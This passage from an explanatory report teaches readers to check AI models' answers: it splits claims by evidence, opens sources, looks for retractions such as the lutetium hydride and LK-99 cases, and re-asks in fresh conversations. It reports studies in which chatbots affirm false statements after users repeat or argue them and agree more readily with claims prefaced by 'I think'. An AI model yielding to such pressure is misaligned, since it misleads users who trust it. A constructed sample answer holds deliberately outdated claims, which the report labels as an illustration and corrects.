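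Developers can use confidence rewards only on questions whose answers they know, which rules out asking whether an open hypothesis is true. They can still ask about the hypothesis's status, though. The answer to "Has anyone observed Hawking radiation from a black hole?" is "no", and a developer could reward a model for giving that answer with high confidence. The IPCC's confidence labels could supply thousands of similar questions.

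Even then, a model might learn to answer direct questions about evidence and still write "black holes evaporate" when a user asks how they end. A fair test would compare answers to indirect questions like this one, with and without the remedy, in fields that the training left out. Specialists could grade the answers with a scoring sheet like the one for the cuprates, but grading both sets would double the cost.

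## Checking a single answer

Better training and retrieval lower a model's average error rate, but a reader usually has to decide whether to believe a single answer. Most people judge the answer by how it reads, which in experiments has worked only slightly better than guessing.

### How readers judge answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. The table shows how well the estimates and the model's confidence each separated right answers from wrong ones when the model gave its usual explanations, as measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is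 chance.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident in nine-word replies that gave no reasons. The extra text did not help them spot errors, since their AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word replies.

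Readers thought an answer much less likely to be correct when its explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can therefore use accurate expressions of doubt, but ordinary answers seldom contain them.

The models are old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time, so trust in them was misplaced more often than it would be on easy questions. But the experiment also shows that suspicion is not enough without better knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those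 questions.

A chat format adds to the problem. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared information presented as coming from a text assistant, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia, and found that people judged it more credible when it was conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot even when it was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". The researchers suggest that verification tools can restore some scepticism.

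### A question about superconductors

Suppose a reader asks an assistant, "Is there a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure?" As of late 2026, nobody has confirmed one. The following answer is constructed for illustration:

> Not quite, but researchers are getting close. A copper oxide containing mercury superconducts at ordinary pressure below about −140 °C. Lanthanum hydride does so at about −20 °C under high pressure, because vibrations of its hydrogen atoms bind the electrons into pairs. In 2023, a paper in *Nature* showed that a lutetium hydride superconducts at 21 °C and a much lower pressure. Chemists may soon make a hydride that does the same without any pressure. Another material, LK-99, could already work at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but its status is debated.

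The answer sounds careful and most of its numbers are correct, but a reader would still think that a room-temperature superconductor exists or soon will.

### Split the answer and ask what kind of claim each part makes

The first step is to write out the claims separately, because one sentence can contain several. The sentence about lanthanum hydride contains a measured temperature and an explanation for it, and someone who confirms the temperature may assume they have also confirmed the explanation.

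The second step is to ask whether somebody observed what the answer claims, inferred it from observations, or only proposed it. The last column gives each claim's status as of late 2026, which the reader doesn't know yet.

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers are getting close | Forecast | An opinion |
| A copper oxide superconducts below about −140 °C at ordinary pressure | Observed | Established since the 1990s |
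| Lanthanum hydride superconducts at about −20 °C under high pressure | Observed | Widely accepted, with a few critics |
| Vibrations of hydrogen atoms bind its electrons | Inferred | Well supported |
| A lutetium hydride superconducts at 21 °C | Reported as observed | Paper retracted, most replications failed |
| A hydride will soon do this without pressure | Proposed | Hypothetical |
| LK-99 may work at room temperature and ordinary pressure | Reported as observed | Refuted |

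LK-99 shows why it helps to ask exactly what somebody observed. In July 2023, a South Korean team announced that this compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen was a superconductor at ordinary pressure, even well above room temperature. The team had observed a sharp drop in electrical resistance and a sample that partly lifted off a magnet, and inferred superconductivity from these observations. Other laboratories traced the drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity that changes its structure near the same temperature, and attributed the partial lifting to ordinary magnetism. Purer crystals of LK-99 turned out to be insulators.

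Only this step directly targets hypotheses presented as facts. It shows that "researchers are getting close" is an opinion and that "may soon make" expresses a hope. But it can't detect a false report of an observation, so the lutetium claim passes. It also doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. "High pressure" for lanthanum hydride means about 1.7 million atmospheres, which rules out any ordinary use, but nothing in the sentence prompts a reader to ask for the number. It helps to ask under what conditions each measurement holds.

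Some claims need more checking than others. If the copper oxide figure were wrong by ten degrees, the answer would still be "no". The LK-99 claim, if true, would change it to "yes", so a reader with five minutes should check that claim first.

### Open the source

The next step is to confirm that each cited source exists and read the passage that is supposed to support the claim. Models often invent references or get their details wrong. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) reports that chatbots asked for ten scientific references did not produce one fully accurate list in 25 attempts.

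If the answer gives no link, the reader can search for the paper's exact title, then compare the verb ("measured", "suggests", "could"), the numbers, and the conditions in the answer with those in the paper. Reading past the abstract also helps. The hoax paper on bixonimania, for example, had warnings in its main text but none in its abstract.

In the example, the lutetium paper is real. *Nature* published it in March 2023, and it reported superconductivity at 21 °C and about 10,000 atmospheres. The only fault at this stage is the word "showed" in the answer; "reported" would have been safer. The original lanthanum hydride paper gives the missing pressure. The LK-99 sentence has no citation, so the reader has to find out independently who is supposedly debating the material.

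Opening the source catches invented papers, details swapped between papers, and limits that the answer left out. It can't catch flaws in the paper itself. A news article is a weaker check than the paper, since the journalist may have left out the same "could" as the model.

### Look for a retraction or a later refutation

Publishers usually put a retraction notice on the article's page, and the Retraction Watch Database collects notices from many journals. The publisher's page for the lutetium paper, for example, shows that *Nature* retracted it in November 2023. Asking the assistant is a poor substitute, since GPT-4o mini never mentioned a retraction in the test described earlier.

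The absence of a notice is only weak evidence that a paper is sound, especially if the paper is recent. An October 2020 paper from the same group as the lutetium paper reported superconductivity in another hydride at 15 °C and about 2.6 million atmospheres. *Nature* retracted it in September 2022, so a reader who looked for a notice in 2021 would have found none.

Some refuted claims never receive a notice. The LK-99 claim became famous through preprints, and a failed replication doesn't normally change the text of a preprint. The reader has to search for later work, for example by adding "replication" or "review" to the material's name. "Its status is debated" was a fair description of LK-99 in early August 2023, but an assistant that repeats it in 2026 is out of date. A true claim can also go out of date without being retracted, for example when a newer measurement beats a temperature record.

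One mistake at this step is to treat a retraction as proof that the result is false. Journals also retract papers for reasons unrelated to whether the result is true, so it is better to find out why. In the lutetium case, the failed replications are a stronger reason to reject the claim than the retraction notice. Another mistake is to treat any criticism as a refutation. Several laboratories have measured superconductivity in lanthanum hydride, and most specialists accept it, but a search for objections will find physicists who dispute the magnetic evidence for superconductivity in hydrides. A reader who gave one critic as much weight as all these specialists would create the false balance that the procedure is supposed to detect.

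### Ask again in a new conversation

The last step is to ask about the doubtful claims in neutral words in a new conversation, because a model's answers are influenced by everything already in the conversation, including the user's mistakes and its own. If the assistant has a memory of past conversations, the reader should switch that memory off first.

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona measured how much a conversation can change a model's answers, in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in September 2026. As Hedrih (2026) describes in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, the researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and put each one to seven models 50 times in a row within one conversation. Annotators who did not know which model had written a reply judged whether it affirmed the falsehood.

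GPT-3.5, from 2022, accepted 3 of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. According to Financial Express, it went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement in 34 of the 100 conversations, so the last reply was no more reliable than an earlier one.

In a second experiment, the researchers argued with the models through 33 increasingly forceful prompts, ending in insults. In a third, they took replies from the first experiment that had affirmed a falsehood and gave them back to the same model in new conversations. The table combines figures from Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT a další chatboty mají znepokojivou slabinu* ("ChatGPT and other chatbots have a worrying weakness") and Кадук.

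| Model | Replies affirming a falsehood, repetition (%) | Replies affirming a falsehood, argument (%) | Errors corrected in a new conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.3 | 2.6 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 22.2 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.08 | 3.5 | 0 |

Of the other two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro affirmed falsehoods in 3.1% of replies under repetition and corrected all of them. Llama 3 70B affirmed falsehoods in 1.4% of replies and corrected 96% of them.

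Two of the most striking numbers are also the least reliable. Claude's 0% is based on only four errors in 5,000 replies. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's 22.2% includes many sarcastic replies, and the annotators agreed least about that model. The first two columns are hard to compare because the arguing prompts restated the falsehood only occasionally.

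All six newer models affirmed false statements under repetition far less often than GPT-3.5. But these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the study doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would respond. Most of the statements were also easy, since the researchers mainly inverted well-known facts. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmed falsehoods.

The same models do much worse on harder material. Tan, Chen and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, was 27.32% after sustained misleading persuasion. A model that rejects a user's claim that fungi are plants may still accept a mistaken claim about hydrides.

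The third experiment supports starting again, though only indirectly. Four models corrected every error once the pressure was gone, but GPT-3.5 corrected fewer than a third. The researchers had included the false reply in the prompt. A neutral question without it might work better, but they did not test that.

In tests of GPT-3, a model from 2020, putting "I think" before a false statement made the model more likely to agree with it, according to the University of Waterloo's *Cheriton researchers find that large language models validate misinformation*. Asking "I think LK-99 works at room temperature, am I right?" invites agreement. A user who instead asks "What did the laboratories that tried to reproduce LK-99 find?" requests evidence without revealing which answer they would like.

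### Why agreement is not proof

Different answers to the same question in three new conversations suggest that the model is guessing. Semantic entropy is based on this idea. Three matching answers can still be false, because they come from the same model and so are not independent evidence.

Suppose an assistant has made 100 claims, of which 80 are true and come up again every time the reader asks. Ten are random errors, each with a 30% chance of appearing in any new answer. The other ten are errors that the model learned in training and always repeats. The reader asks three more times and keeps only the claims that appear every time. On average, the number of false claims left is

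$$10 + 10\times 0.3^3 = 10.27$$

so the share of false claims falls from 20% to 11.4%. Asking a hundred more times would reduce it only to 11.1%, because nearly all the random errors have already gone and the learned ones never will.

A model could easily have learned an error about LK-99. People wrote a great deal about it in the summer of 2023, before the replications failed, and a model trained on that text might call the claim "debated" every time it is asked. In the test of business hypotheses, GPT-5 mini repeated many of its errors every time. Asking another company's model is a somewhat better check, but the two models' training text probably overlaps. Readers can therefore use disagreement between answers to decide which claims to look up, but they still need to open the source when the answers agree.

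### The answer after checking

With the labels restored, a short answer to the question could read as follows. It is also constructed for illustration:

> No, as of late 2026, nobody has confirmed a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A copper oxide containing mercury works at ordinary pressure, but only below about −140 °C. Lanthanum hydride works at about −20 °C but needs about 1.7 million atmospheres. *Nature* retracted a 2023 report of superconductivity at 21 °C in a lutetium hydride, and most attempts to reproduce it failed. Other laboratories tested LK-99 and found that it is not a superconductor. Some researchers hope to find a hydride that needs little or no pressure, but nobody has made one that works near room temperature.
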